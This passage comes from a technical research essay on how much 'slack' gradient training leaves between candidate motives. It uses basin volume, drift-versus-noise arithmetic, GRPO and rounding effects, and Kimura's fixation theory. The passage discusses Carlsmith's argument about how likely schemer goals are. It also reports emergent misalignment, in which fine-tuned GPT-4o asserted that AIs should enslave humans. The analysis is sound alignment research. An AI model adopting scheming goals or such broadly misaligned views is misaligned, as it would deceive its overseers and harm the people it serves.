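| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The advantage of gradient-based training generally shrank with more data across three networks and two datasets, but it was still 5 to 14 percentage points with 600 images. The networks had at most 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, and a single volume estimate took up to 645 hours, so it is hard to know whether the advantage would disappear in a large language model.

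Networks with equal test accuracy can still be different kinds of solution. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled by volume with networks trained with AdamW on modular arithmetic, and both kinds solved the task. After memorizing additional noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%. Training had evidently found solutions that were unusual among those with the same accuracy.

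These experiments suggest that volume rules out a vast number of very unlikely solutions but is less reliable for choosing among the plausible ones. One reason is that the chance of reaching a solution depends on how many starting points lead to it, which can differ from the volume of the low-loss region around it. For example, a narrow pit at the bottom of a wide valley has little low-loss volume, but training reaches it from many starting points.

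Cheese on a Dish shows how hard it is to separate volume from other explanations. With six identical dish grids, the network's response to the dish depends on the sum of six weights, which means many more combinations of weights produce a strong response. If the weights start as independent Gaussian variables with the same distribution, their sum is about 80 times as likely as a single weight to exceed three of that weight's standard deviations. But SGD also changes the sum six times as fast as a single weight, because all six weights receive the same gradient. Either effect could explain why the agents became more likely to pursue the dish.

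### Rewriting the parameters

A basin's volume depends on the coordinates used for the parameters. Suppose a change of coordinates makes distances around candidate A ten times larger but leaves those around candidate B the same. With d parameters, A's volume grows by a factor of 10^d, although both networks still compute the same functions. It seems odd that a change of notation could make a candidate more likely.

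The learning coefficient λ avoids this problem. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates multiplies the volume V(ε) by a factor that stays between two positive constants. Such a factor doesn't affect how fast the volume shrinks as ε approaches zero, so λ stays the same, but it does affect the volume at any fixed ε and therefore the terms that Watanabe's formula drops.

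One can also measure volume as a probability under the distribution of initial parameters, as Scherlis and Belrose do. If a change of coordinates stretches the region, it lowers the probability density by the same factor, so the region's probability stays the same.

Some dependence on coordinates may even be desirable in a measure meant to predict SGD, because SGD itself depends on them. If u = 10w, the slope with respect to u is a tenth of the slope with respect to w, and a step in u moves w only a hundredth as far as a step in w with the same learning rate. Similarly, Peleg and Hein found that changing the scale of the initial weights raised the accuracy of SGD by almost 13 points but made no difference to the classifiers they drew at random.

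### Why counting goals is not enough

Carlsmith argues that many different goals lead to scheming, but using the number of those goals to estimate the chance of a schemer would assume that every goal is equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found that functions that fit the same training data can differ in probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude, with a tiny fraction of the functions holding most of the probability.

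Suppose one honest goal occupies a fraction 10⁻²⁰ of parameter space, and a million scheming goals occupy 10⁻³⁰ each. The scheming goals occupy 10⁻²⁴ in total, so the honest goal is 10,000 times as likely as all of them combined. A million alternatives offset only about 20 bits of extra complexity in each. Many small basins can still have more total volume than a large one, so one has to add up the volumes.

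A goal that is simple to describe doesn't necessarily have a large volume either. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1, whose output is

w⁸ × (simple function) + (1 − w⁸) × (random lookup table)

The simple function has a learning coefficient of ½, and the lookup table has one of 1/16. If the loss is the square of the unwanted function's share, then at a permitted loss of 10⁻⁸ the lookup table occupies 32% of the range of w and the simple function about 0.001%. The researchers call the example contrived. They suspect that parameters in real networks behave more like a program's source code, in which case shorter descriptions might well correspond to larger volumes.

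Watanabe's formula at least puts Carlsmith's two small numbers into the same units. Carlsmith estimated that a simpler goal could let a schemer use at most a million fewer parameters. If each parameter saved lowers the learning coefficient by ½, as in a quadratic basin, the schemer gains 500,000 × log n in log odds. With n equal to a trillion training tokens, that is about 14 million, and a loss gap of 0.000014 per token would cancel it. If n is instead a million updates, the gap would have to be 6.9, which is more than the loss of a trained language model.

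## The number of updates that separate two candidates

Every training run has a definite number of updates, whatever takes the place of Watanabe's n, so one can define slack by adding up the updates' effects. A run separates two candidates if its updates favor the better one often and strongly enough for the total to exceed the accumulated noise. Otherwise, it leaves slack between them. Only effective updates, those that carry usable information about which candidate scores better, add to the total.

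### How drift overtakes noise

Suppose each update moves the network toward the better candidate by m on average, with a standard deviation of s. After N independent updates, the average movement, or drift, is Nm. Because variances add, the noise is s√N, so

ratio after N updates = Nm ÷ (s√N) = (m/s)√N

With a hundred times as many updates, the drift is a hundred times larger but the noise is only ten times larger. The ratio of drift to noise reaches 1 after N = (s/m)² updates.

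In the running example, the ratio for one batch of 512 episodes is about 0.009 if each candidate plays its own episodes. The ratio for the total therefore reaches 1 after about 12,200 updates, or 6.25 million episodes, which is as many as a single batch would need. The number of episodes is v²/(αC)² whatever the batch size, so batch size affects only the number of updates. Making the cupcake half as common, or halving the reward at stake, quadruples the number of both updates and episodes.

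Even at a ratio of 1, about 16% of runs will have moved toward the wrong candidate if the noise is normally distributed. A ratio of 2 lowers this to 2.3% but takes four times as many updates.

N also depends on which noise applies, and more strongly than the single-batch result did, because N depends on the square of the ratio. The policy-gradient rows assume that the model currently acts like each candidate half the time.

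| Noise in the comparison | Ratio for one update | Updates to reach 1 | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both candidates play the same episodes | 0.72 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Policy gradient, behavior differs only when there is a cupcake | 0.14 | 49 | 25,000 |
| Each candidate plays its own episodes | 0.009 | 12,200 | 6.25 million |
| Policy gradient, behavior differs in every episode | 0.0045 | 48,800 | 25 million |

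Counting how many updates favor each candidate would not be enough. With separate episodes, 50.4% of updates favor the coin-seeker, so it leads by only about 90 after 12,200 updates. With shared episodes, no update would favor the gold-seeker.

These numbers are within the range of real training runs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 updates on 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. A run of that length with the gap in the running example would end with a ratio between 0.5 and 73, depending on the row of the table. The real noise would differ somewhat, because each batch contained 16 attempts at each of 32 questions instead of 512 independent episodes.

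### Why the starting point matters

Even without noise, a run can end before the better candidate has taken over. Suppose a policy acts on motive A with probability p and on motive B otherwise, and A earns Δ more reward on average. The expected reward is then pΔ plus a constant. Let the policy have a single parameter, the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Since dp/dz = p(1 − p), the exact gradient of the reward is Δp(1 − p), and each update is

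new z = old z + ηΔp(1 − p)

where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is one half but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. A policy that seldom acts on A has few chances to reinforce it.

For small steps, the number of updates needed is the integral of 1/(ηΔp(1 − p)) over z. If the initial odds against A are k to 1, reaching p = ½ takes

N = (k − 1/k + 2 ln k) ÷ (ηΔ)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gap of 0.001, this gives:

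| Starting probability of A | Updates with the plain gradient | Updates with the natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 133,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 million | 46,000 |
| 0.001 | 10.1 million | 69,000 |

Every row uses the same reward gap and learning rate. After 500,000 plain updates, A would be in the majority if it started at 10%, but at about 2% if it started at 1%.

The natural gradient in the last column divides the plain gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the parameter changes the policy's behavior. For log-odds, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), so the factor cancels and every update raises z by ηΔ. In the general form that *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives, each update multiplies an action's probability by exp(η × value) and then rescales the probabilities. After N updates, the odds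 are therefore

odds for A = initial odds for A × exp(NηΔ)

This formula resembles the temperature formulas, with 1/(Nη) in place of the temperature. Unlike the per-batch ratio, it also accounts for priors. If the prior odds are 20 to 1 against A, it takes ln(20)/(ηΔ) updates, or about 30,000, to overcome them.

The natural gradient doesn't make the data more informative, however. When training estimates the gradient from samples, dividing by p(1 − p) enlarges the noise as much as the signal. A run that needs fewer updates also averages over fewer episodes, so chance affects its outcome more.

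A third candidate can make the plain gradient even slower. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, computed exact updates for a choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The policy first drifted toward the second-best action and took over 7,000 updates to escape. At the start, the parameter for the second-best action grows more than four times as fast as the one for the best action, mainly because the policy chooses it five times as often. So even without noise, the odds between the two best actions initially shift toward the worse one. The delay can be far longer in problems with many steps. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a worst case in which the delay grows faster than exponentially with how far ahead the agent must plan.

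Any definition that compares only two candidates has difficulty when a third behavior is present. A coin-seeker might score higher than a gold-seeker but still become less common relative to it while both replace a more common, less competent behavior.

### Situations and behavior that never come up

In the running example, only about 4,900 of the 12,200 batches contain a cupcake, and the model must also sometimes go for the coin in those episodes. If it does so 1% of the time, only about one batch in 195, or roughly 60 in the whole run, contains an example of the better behavior. In the other cupcake episodes, the model behaves as usual and gets about the reward the baseline predicts, so the update has little effect on the choice.

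At the extreme, the model never tries the better behavior. Turner's example is AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft. Suppose a sequence of 300 precise actions triggered a glitch worth a million points of reward. A policy that exploited the glitch would score far above any other, but training updates the network only on what happened in its games. Even if AlphaStar chose each of the 300 actions with a probability of 90%, it would complete the sequence about once in 50 trillion attempts. In 5.3 million attempts, it would have about a one in ten million chance of completing the sequence even once, so the number of effective updates would almost certainly be zero despite the enormous loss gap.

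Turner also suspected that unlimited training might not be enough, because the policy may settle on its existing strategies and become less and less likely to find the glitch. For example, if the chance of finding it starts at one in a million and falls by 0.1% with each attempt, the expected number of discoveries over an infinite run is 0.001.

### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

GRPO also gets no gradient from a prompt when all attempts pass or all fail, because each attempt's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) is then zero. For G independent attempts with a pass rate of p, the probability of this is

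p^G + (1 − p)^G

With groups of eight, it is under 1% at a pass rate of one half and 92% at a pass rate of 1%.

Estimating the share of groups with identical rewards from the average pass rate gives too low a figure, because many prompts are either very easy or very hard. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on school mathematics problems. In one run with groups of four attempts, 69% of the 800 logged groups had identical rewards. Every attempt failed in about 55% of the groups and passed in 14.5%. If every prompt had a pass rate equal to the model's initial accuracy, about 25%, the expected share of groups with identical rewards would have been 32%.

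The same model, trained on the same problems for the same number of updates, learned very different amounts depending on the group size and how advantages were assigned. After 200 updates, it answered 28% of test problems correctly with groups of four, barely more than before training, and 82% with groups of eight. When Nie and colleagues kept groups of four but gave every correct attempt an advantage of +1 and every wrong attempt −1, accuracy reached 74%.

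In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the share of identical groups in six models trained with groups of eight. It ranged from 28% in a model with 14 billion parameters to 45% in one with half a billion. Across 245 training configurations, the share in the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy. Some of that correlation may exist because the configurations differed in model size and problem difficulty, which also affect accuracy.

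Some updates have zero gradient. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics. In about 70% of the steps, every group failed, so the loss and the gradient were exactly zero. The log looked so much like one from a broken run that the developers drafted an order to stop training. In the remaining steps, the average reward was 0.48.

Rewards within a group can differ for reasons unrelated to motives, such as an arithmetic slip in one attempt. The share of groups with mixed rewards is therefore only an upper limit on the share that helps separate two candidates. Groups with identical rewards waste attempts, but they add no noise to the policy gradient.

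### Late updates at a low learning rate

An update at a tenth of the learning rate contributes a tenth of the drift. If the learning rate at update t is ηₜ, and the slope toward the better candidate has mean mₜ and standard deviation sₜ, then

ratio after N updates = Σ ηₜmₜ ÷ √(Σ ηₜ²sₜ²)

Suppose the slope and the gradient noise stay constant while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. The total drift is half of what it would be at the initial rate, and the accumulated noise is 58% of what it would be, so the ratio of drift to noise is still 87% as large. Decay is therefore a bigger obstacle for a candidate that starts far behind than for one whose advantage is hard to detect.

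Developers have good reasons to lower the learning rate during training. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a GRPO run at a constant rate peaked near step 200 and collapsed to almost no reward by step 280. The main experiments raised the rate over the first tenth of the run, then lowered it along a cosine curve to 15% of its peak. If the slope is constant, this schedule produces about 57% as much drift as training at the peak rate throughout, and only 3% of that drift comes from the last tenth of the updates.

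Late updates may also be noisier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, found that the length of the gradient grew late in training, when the true signal should have been shrinking, and inferred that noise increasingly dominated the gradient. Their remedy halves the learning rate repeatedly until it reaches 10% of its initial value. At that rate, even if the signal is just as strong, ten updates produce only as much drift as one did at the initial rate.

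Lower learning rates don't necessarily hurt the final score, though. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared a linearly decaying rate with constant rates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The decaying rate finished with a score 0.035 higher than a constant rate of 0.000002, and its difference from a constant rate of 0.000001 was too small to distinguish from zero. Small late steps can average out noise in behavior the model has already learned, but a rare motive that is still mostly unlearned would benefit much less.

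### Changes lost to rounding

Training computations often use weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format with fewer than three significant decimal digits. Neighboring BF16 values near a weight w are about |w|/128 apart, so rounding to the nearest value hides any change smaller than about |w|/256.

*Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) studies a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose median weight magnitude is 0.025. A weight of that size must move by a total of about 0.00006 before its rounded BF16 value changes, while an Adam update at a common RL learning rate is roughly 0.000001. The change would take about 61 updates even if they all moved the weight in the same direction. After one update, 99.42% of the rounded weights still had their initial values, and after four, 98.84% did. In FP16, which has finer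 spacing, 90.79% did after four updates.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. About 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same at each RL update, although about 99% of the parameters had nonzero gradients.

Rounding to BF16 delays most of these changes rather than discarding them, because training programs usually keep a second copy of the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format. Small updates accumulate in that copy until the rounded value changes. Until then, the model that generates the attempts is out of date. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) estimates the lag at 50 to 150 updates for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In one test on 64 logic puzzles, a single update raised accuracy from 17% to 84% when the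 model used its FP32 weights, while the BF16 version stayed at 19% for three updates.

A lag of 150 updates is a small part of a run with 10,000, so it should have little effect on slack unless the learning rate falls. As the rate approaches zero, the wait for each rounded value to change grows without limit, and the model that generates the attempts freezes. Rounding does much more harm if training stores only the BF16 weights, because each of the 61 updates then rounds away separately and the weight never moves, however consistent the signal is. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that, in this setting, the share of changes that survive rounding is roughly proportional to the learning rate. The size of each surviving change is also meant to be proportional to the rate, so halving the rate would cut progress to about a quarter. *What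 Should We Freeze?* (2026) estimated that, at the learning rate used in the final fifth of a fine-tuning schedule outside RL, rounding would freeze 84% of the weights it considered.

Stochastic rounding avoids the problem by choosing randomly between the two nearest values, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. An update of 0.000001 to the median weight then has about a 1 in 122 chance of moving it to the next representable value. Nazemi and colleagues found that using stochastic rounding to convert FP32 weights to BF16 made learning as fast as in FP16.

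*The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared initial and final weights in BF16 and found that 36% to 92% were unchanged after RL, versus typically 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. But a motive doesn't require a fixed share of the weights to change, so these percentages can't be converted directly into slack.

### A count that changes with the model

Counting updates explains several results that a loss gap alone cannot. It takes into account how often the model already acts on a motive, which behavior it never tries, and how long training runs. Cheese on a Dish found a benefit from longer training, which fits the last factor.

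Each update changes the chance that later updates will be informative. *Composition-RL* (2026) tracked a four-billion-parameter model on 12,000 mathematics prompts. By the later stages, the model solved about three quarters of them on every attempt, which left roughly 3,000 that could still produce a signal. Other prompts start to produce a signal as training proceeds. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) retried prompts that had earlier been too hard or too easy to give a signal, and by the end these prompts made up three quarters of the informative groups. A developer therefore can't estimate the number of effective updates in a run by extrapolating from the first hundred steps.

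In the two-motive example, such an extrapolation fails badly even with an exact gradient. A policy that starts with p = 0.01 takes about 514,000 updates to reach 0.02. At that pace, reaching one half would take 25 million updates, but the policy gets there after 1.08 million because p rises faster as it grows.

The same feedback affects the noise. The √N rule assumes that the slope and the noise stay roughly constant. But if bad luck early in the run lowers p, the policy tries A less often and its later updates become weaker, so the early error doesn't simply cancel out.

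Effective updates do not all have the same effect. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often each prompt had mixed rewards and so contributed to a GRPO update. The 156 prompts on which the model improved slowly contributed 2.14 times per run on average, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. But 35 of those slow prompts contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt.

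Updates that don't compare A and B can also change how many RL updates are needed to separate them. Suppose developers first fine-tune the model on examples that happen to raise p from 0.01 to 0.1. These examples contain no information about which motive earns more reward, but training on them shortens the RL run by about 950,000 updates. A forecast based on this definition therefore needs an estimate of p at the start of RL and new estimates as the run proceeds.

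## Natural selection against random drift

Population geneticists have long had a way to combine a starting share, a small advantage and accumulated noise into one forecast. They needed it because chance can eliminate a slightly helpful mutation or spread a slightly harmful one through a whole species.

### Selection, drift and population size

The selection coefficient s is the relative advantage of one copy of a gene variant. If s is 0.001, the variant leaves about 0.1% more copies in the next generation than the alternative. Genetic drift is the random part of the change in how common a variant is. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic) gives the example of a forest fire, which can kill all the deer that carry a mutation for digesting grass better.

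Most animals have two copies of each gene, so N animals have 2N copies. If a fraction x of the copies are the new variant, one generation changes x by

mean: s·x(1 − x)

variance: x(1 − x)/(2N)

Drift is weaker in a large population because more of the chance events cancel out. N is the effective population size, the size of an idealized, randomly mating population with the same amount of drift. It is usually smaller than the number of living animals. Kimura (1995), in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, describes N as roughly the number of breeding adults.

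Selection is weak when s is small compared with 1/(2N). With an effective population of 10,000, that threshold is 0.00005.

### Kimura's formula

A variant reaches fixation when every copy of the gene in the population is that variant. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the chance of this from the mean and variance above. For a variant that starts at frequency p, it is

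u(p) = (1 − e^(−4Nsp)) ÷ (1 − e^(−4Ns))

A new mutation starts as a single copy, so p is 1/(2N) and

U = (1 − e^(−2s)) ÷ (1 − e^(−4Ns))

As s approaches zero, U approaches 1/(2N), because each of the 2N copies then has the same chance. For a population of 10,000, the formula gives:

| Selection coefficient (s) | 4Ns | Chance of fixation | Compared with a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | −40 | about 10⁻²⁰ | practically zero |
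| −0.00001 | −0.4 | 0.0041% | 0.81 times |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0050% | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.4 | 0.0061% | 1.21 times |
| 0.00005 | 2 | 0.012% | 2.3 times |
| 0.001 | 40 | 0.20% | 40 times |

A selective advantage (s) of 0.00001 raises the chance of fixation by only 21%, while an advantage of 0.001 raises it about 40-fold. Kimura treats a mutation as effectively neutral when 4Ns is far below 1, and considers selection dominant once Ns reaches 2. Even when selection dominates, it is unreliable for any single mutation. With s = 0.001, 99.8% of new mutations disappear, so a variant has to arise about 500 times, on average, to become fixed once.

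The chance for an advantage s divided by the chance for an equal disadvantage is almost exactly exp(4Ns). If a population switches between two variants through rare mutations that are equally common in both directions, its long-run odds of having the better variant are also exp(4Ns), or 1.5 to 1 for an advantage of 0.00001 and more than 10¹⁷ to 1 for 0.001. If mutations toward the worse variant are 20 times as common, which amounts to a prior of 20 to 1 against the better one, the population is still more likely to have the better one when 4Ns exceeds ln 20, which requires s to be above 0.000075.

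When s is close to zero, the outcome depends almost entirely on the prior. If each copy of a gene mutates with probability μ per generation, the population produces 2Nμ new neutral mutations, and each has a 1/(2N) chance of fixation. The product is μ, so the rate of neutral change depends only on how often the mutations arise. Neutral change may be very common. Kimura estimated in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968) that mammals had replaced about one pair of DNA letters every two years. Selection could not have driven so many replacements without causing more deaths or failures to breed than a mammal species could tolerate, so he concluded that most of the mutations must be nearly neutral.

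The formula gives the eventual outcome but not the time it takes, which Kimura and Ohta (1969) worked out in *The Average Number of Generations until Fixation of a Mutant Gene*. A neutral mutation that reaches fixation takes 4N generations on average, or 40,000 in a population of 10,000. The time varies widely, with a standard deviation of 54% of the average, according to Kimura (1970) in *The length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant*.

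### A policy as a population

In training, the loss or reward gap corresponds to the selection coefficient, and the batch size and learning rate together correspond to population size. One can work out this correspondence exactly for a very simple policy.

Suppose again that a policy acts on motive A with probability p and on motive B otherwise, and that A earns Δ more reward on average. Let a be 1 in episodes where the model acts on A and 0 in the others. The natural-gradient update for p is

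new p = old p + η × batch average of [(reward − baseline)(a − p)]

If unrelated luck gives the reward a standard deviation of v, and the baseline is accurate, one update with B episodes changes p by

mean: ηΔ·p(1 − p)

variance: (η²v²/B)·p(1 − p)

These have the same form as the equations for a gene, with s = ηΔ and 2N = B/(η²v²). It follows that

4Ns = 2BΔ ÷ (ηv²)

This is the reward gap divided by ηv²/(2B), which has the same form as the noise temperature.

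With a gap of 0.0002, 512 episodes per batch, v = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the policy behaves like a population of about 102,000 with a selection coefficient of 0.00002. The value of 4Ns is 8.2. Kimura's formula then gives the chance that the policy eventually acts only on the better motive:

| Starting probability of A | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9% | 56% |
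| 10% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 98% | practically 100% |

A motive that starts at 1% disappears in 92% of runs at the higher learning rate, even though the long-run odds in its favor are exp(8.2), or about 3,600 to 1. Once p reaches zero, the model never acts on A, so reward cannot bring it back, just as a lost gene variant can return only through a new mutation.

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth helps as much as starting with ten times the probability, but it also makes selection ten times slower. Without noise, A needs about 230,000 updates to rise from 1% to 50% at the higher rate and 2.3 million at the lower one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run had 10,400 updates. After 10,400 updates at the higher rate, a motive that started at 10% would be at about 12% on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. For runs of this length, the mean and variance per update are more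 useful than the chance of eventual fixation.

In supervised training, both candidates face the same examples, so training fits a different part of Kimura's theory, in which a variant's advantage changes randomly from one generation to the next, for example with the weather. A larger population does not average out this noise. Even in an infinitely large population, a variant with a positive average advantage can disappear if the variance of the advantage is more than twice its average. In Kimura's example, the average is a tenth of the variance, and a variant that starts at 1% has about a 3% chance of fixation.

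A minibatch plays the same role as one season's weather. In the cupcake example, with both candidates on the same episodes, the average advantage per update is ηαC and its variance is about η²αC²/B. Twice the average divided by the variance is 2B/(ηC), or 51,200 at a learning rate of 0.1. This is so far above Kimura's threshold of 1 that the better candidate would almost certainly win eventually. The cupcake's rarity, α, cancels out of the ratio and affects only how long this takes.

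### Evolutionary algorithms that approximate SGD

Kucharavy and colleagues showed that a kind of simulated evolution approximates SGD. Their algorithm tries N small random changes to a network's parameters, measures the loss on a minibatch after each one, and keeps the best. They proved that, on a smooth loss surface, the chosen change converges on average to the SGD step for that minibatch as N grows and the step size shrinks.

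In practice, the algorithm runs far from this limit. In 100 dimensions, a random direction has roughly one chance in 10³¹ of falling within 30 degrees of the gradient. But the algorithm worked with 20 samples per step on a network with 9,854 parameters. After 800 steps, the network classified over 60% of handwritten digits correctly. The researchers explain that large networks have many directions that lower the loss. At a random starting point, about half of all directions do. The algorithm can therefore succeed without following the path SGD would take, so its success is little evidence that the two methods would select the same goal.

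The theory also assumes that Ns is much larger than 1, which means selection is strong enough to determine whether each mutation spreads. The question about slack concerns gaps for which Ns is small, so the theory does not cover it.

### The dispute over equivalence

*Genes did misalignment first*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Oly Sourbut with a set of conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent, and takes this to mean that the same inputs lead to the same outputs. Sourbut proved a weaker result about the average step, in a post on the forum LessWrong.

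In the basic model, a parent has an unchanged copy and a copy with a tiny random mutation, and one of them becomes the next parent. Fitness is a fixed function f of a genome made of continuous numbers, mutations are equally likely in every direction, and genomes do not mix. Call the mutation m. The mutant's advantage is then about m · ∇f. If it survives with probability ½ + c(m · ∇f), the average step is

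E[ m(½ + c m · ∇f) ] = cσ²∇f

where σ² is the variance of the mutation in each direction. The ½ drops out because m and −m are equally likely. On average, the genome moves up the fitness gradient.

A commenter objected that SGD noise has a different structure from the noise in random mutation. If two parameters have an average slope of zero but their slopes on each example always rise and fall together, SGD always moves both in the same direction, while random mutation moves them independently. Sourbut granted that the post had not shown equivalence for the noise but called this a minor detail, and later added that a model with varying environments could produce such correlations. The difference may be minor for the claim that both processes climb a gradient, but it is central to slack because the noise between two candidates determines how small a gap training can act on.

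The same commenter pointed out that the step size in Sourbut's model can depend on the gradient in ways that SGD's does not. With the survival probability above, the average step is proportional to the gradient, as in SGD. But if the fitter copy always survives, the average step is equally long on gentle and steep slopes, so a tiny advantage would move a single-number genome as fast as a large one. Sourbut answered that optimizers such as Adam also rescale their steps, and doubted that the differences mattered for the conclusions people draw from the analogy. The commenter replied that developers keep inventing new optimizers because the differences do matter. The GRPO runs in which AdamW improved accuracy and Muon destroyed it support the commenter on this point.

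The commenter's third objection was that a real population occupies many places at once. On a network's loss landscape, it would soon split into separate branches and resemble many training runs instead of one. Sourbut's second model has a larger population, in which organisms exchange genes until each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears, so it rules out the split by assumption. Sourbut considered the formation of separate species irrelevant to the comparison, since gradient descent doesn't have it either. That is a reasonable defense of the model as a description of SGD, but omitting species formation makes the model less like actual evolution.

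Another participant in a related discussion used "slack" differently, to contrast evolution, which selects genomes that shape minds only indirectly, with SGD, which changes the network that produces the behavior. Sourbut thought this exaggerated the control that SGD provides and noted that training on human feedback is also indirect, because the updates come from a learned reward model. Such indirectness can give the wrong candidate a higher score. No amount of selection would correct that, so it is a separate problem from a small gap hidden by noise.

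### One threshold for each pair

The comparison with biology supports a threshold that depends on both the gap and the noise. A selective advantage of 0.00001 has almost no effect in a population of 10,000, but in a population of 10 million it gives 4Ns = 400, so selection dominates drift. Similarly, whether a reward gap of 0.0002 is small depends on the batch size, learning rate and variance.

Adhikari and colleagues compare evolution and SGD in the same mathematical framework. In a standard model of evolution, the matrix for random drift is proportional to the matrix for the response to selection, and the effective population size, N, sets the proportion for all variants. In SGD, the response is the same for every parameter, while the noise depends on the loss function and on how the program forms its batches. The two matrices are generally not proportional, so no single number can replace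 N for the whole training run.

Some of the scaling still holds. Adhikari and colleagues find that multiplying the batch size and the learning rate by the same factor leaves the long-run distribution unchanged, as long as the batches remain a small part of the data. The simple policy also has this property, because 4Ns depends on B/η.

But even with that policy's batch size and learning rate fixed, N depends on which candidates we compare. The figure of 102,000 applies when the two motives lead to different behavior in every episode. If they differ only in the one episode in a thousand that has a cupcake, luck in the other episodes no longer affects p. With the same average gap of 0.0002, the variance is a thousand times smaller, N is 102 million and 4Ns is 8,200. Given a long enough run, a motive that starts at 1% then wins almost every time instead of 7.9% of the time.

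## Fine-tuning a language model under 29 learning-rate schedules

The temperature and drift formulas imply that changing the noise in training can change which candidate wins. One experiment on emergent misalignment in language models comes close to testing this. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes behaves badly on unrelated questions. Such training could produce either a habit of giving bad answers on one topic or a broad change of character.

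Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, for instance asserting that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

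The two candidates, a narrow habit and a broad change, resemble the coin-seeker and the gold-seeker. Every training example is a coding request with a flawed answer, and a model with either one would give such an answer. No example obviously distinguishes the candidates, so the loss gap should be close to zero. It may not be exactly zero, because the candidates could still give the same tokens different probabilities.

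### Training loss and broad alignment

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for training runs that would produce the narrow habit without broad misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Phi-4 with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The datasets included insecure code, risky financial advice, and bad medical and car-maintenance advice. Two others contained the highest-rated and lowest-rated human answers to chemistry questions. Even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones, so part of the effect may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from bad examples.

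The researchers tested the models on 24 questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, 320 questions about harmful subjects, and 1,414 questions of the kind users commonly ask. Each model answered each question 50 or 100 times. Other language models scored the answers from 0 to 100 for harmlessness and for alignment with human values. The researchers used several of these judge models, but only one in each comparison.

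In most cases, broad misalignment rose as the loss on the narrow training data fell, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the loss. More thorough training therefore did not confine the bad behavior to the topic of the examples. If developers reduce slack by training longer on such data, they may increase the broad misalignment, because nothing in the data penalizes it.

### The 29 schedules

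The conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports 29 learning-rate schedules, all used to fine-tune one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on one dataset of risky financial advice. Some schedules warmed up for 5, 30 or 80 steps, then lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, with or without restarts that raised it again. Others raised and lowered the rate in repeated cycles. The cosine runs lasted about 300 steps.

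Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large difference in score in such a pair might mean that the better run reached a different solution. The table gives the largest such difference for several sets of questions, and the correlation between training loss and alignment score across runs.

| Questions | Number | Average alignment score | Largest difference | Correlation with loss |
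|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 38.3 | 16.1 | 0.83 |
| Common user questions | 24 | 34.4 | 9.9 | 0.42 |
| Common user questions | 200 | 34.2 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| Harmful subjects | 24 | 18.5 | 14.4 | 0.44 |
| Harmful subjects | 320 | 18.4 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

The differences of 10 to 16 points appear only with 24 questions, and they shrink to 4.1 and 1.5 points with the largest sets. Harmlessness scores show the same pattern, with largest differences of 4.1 and 2.1 points. Since 29 runs form 406 pairs, one would expect the most extreme pair to differ by a few points by chance.

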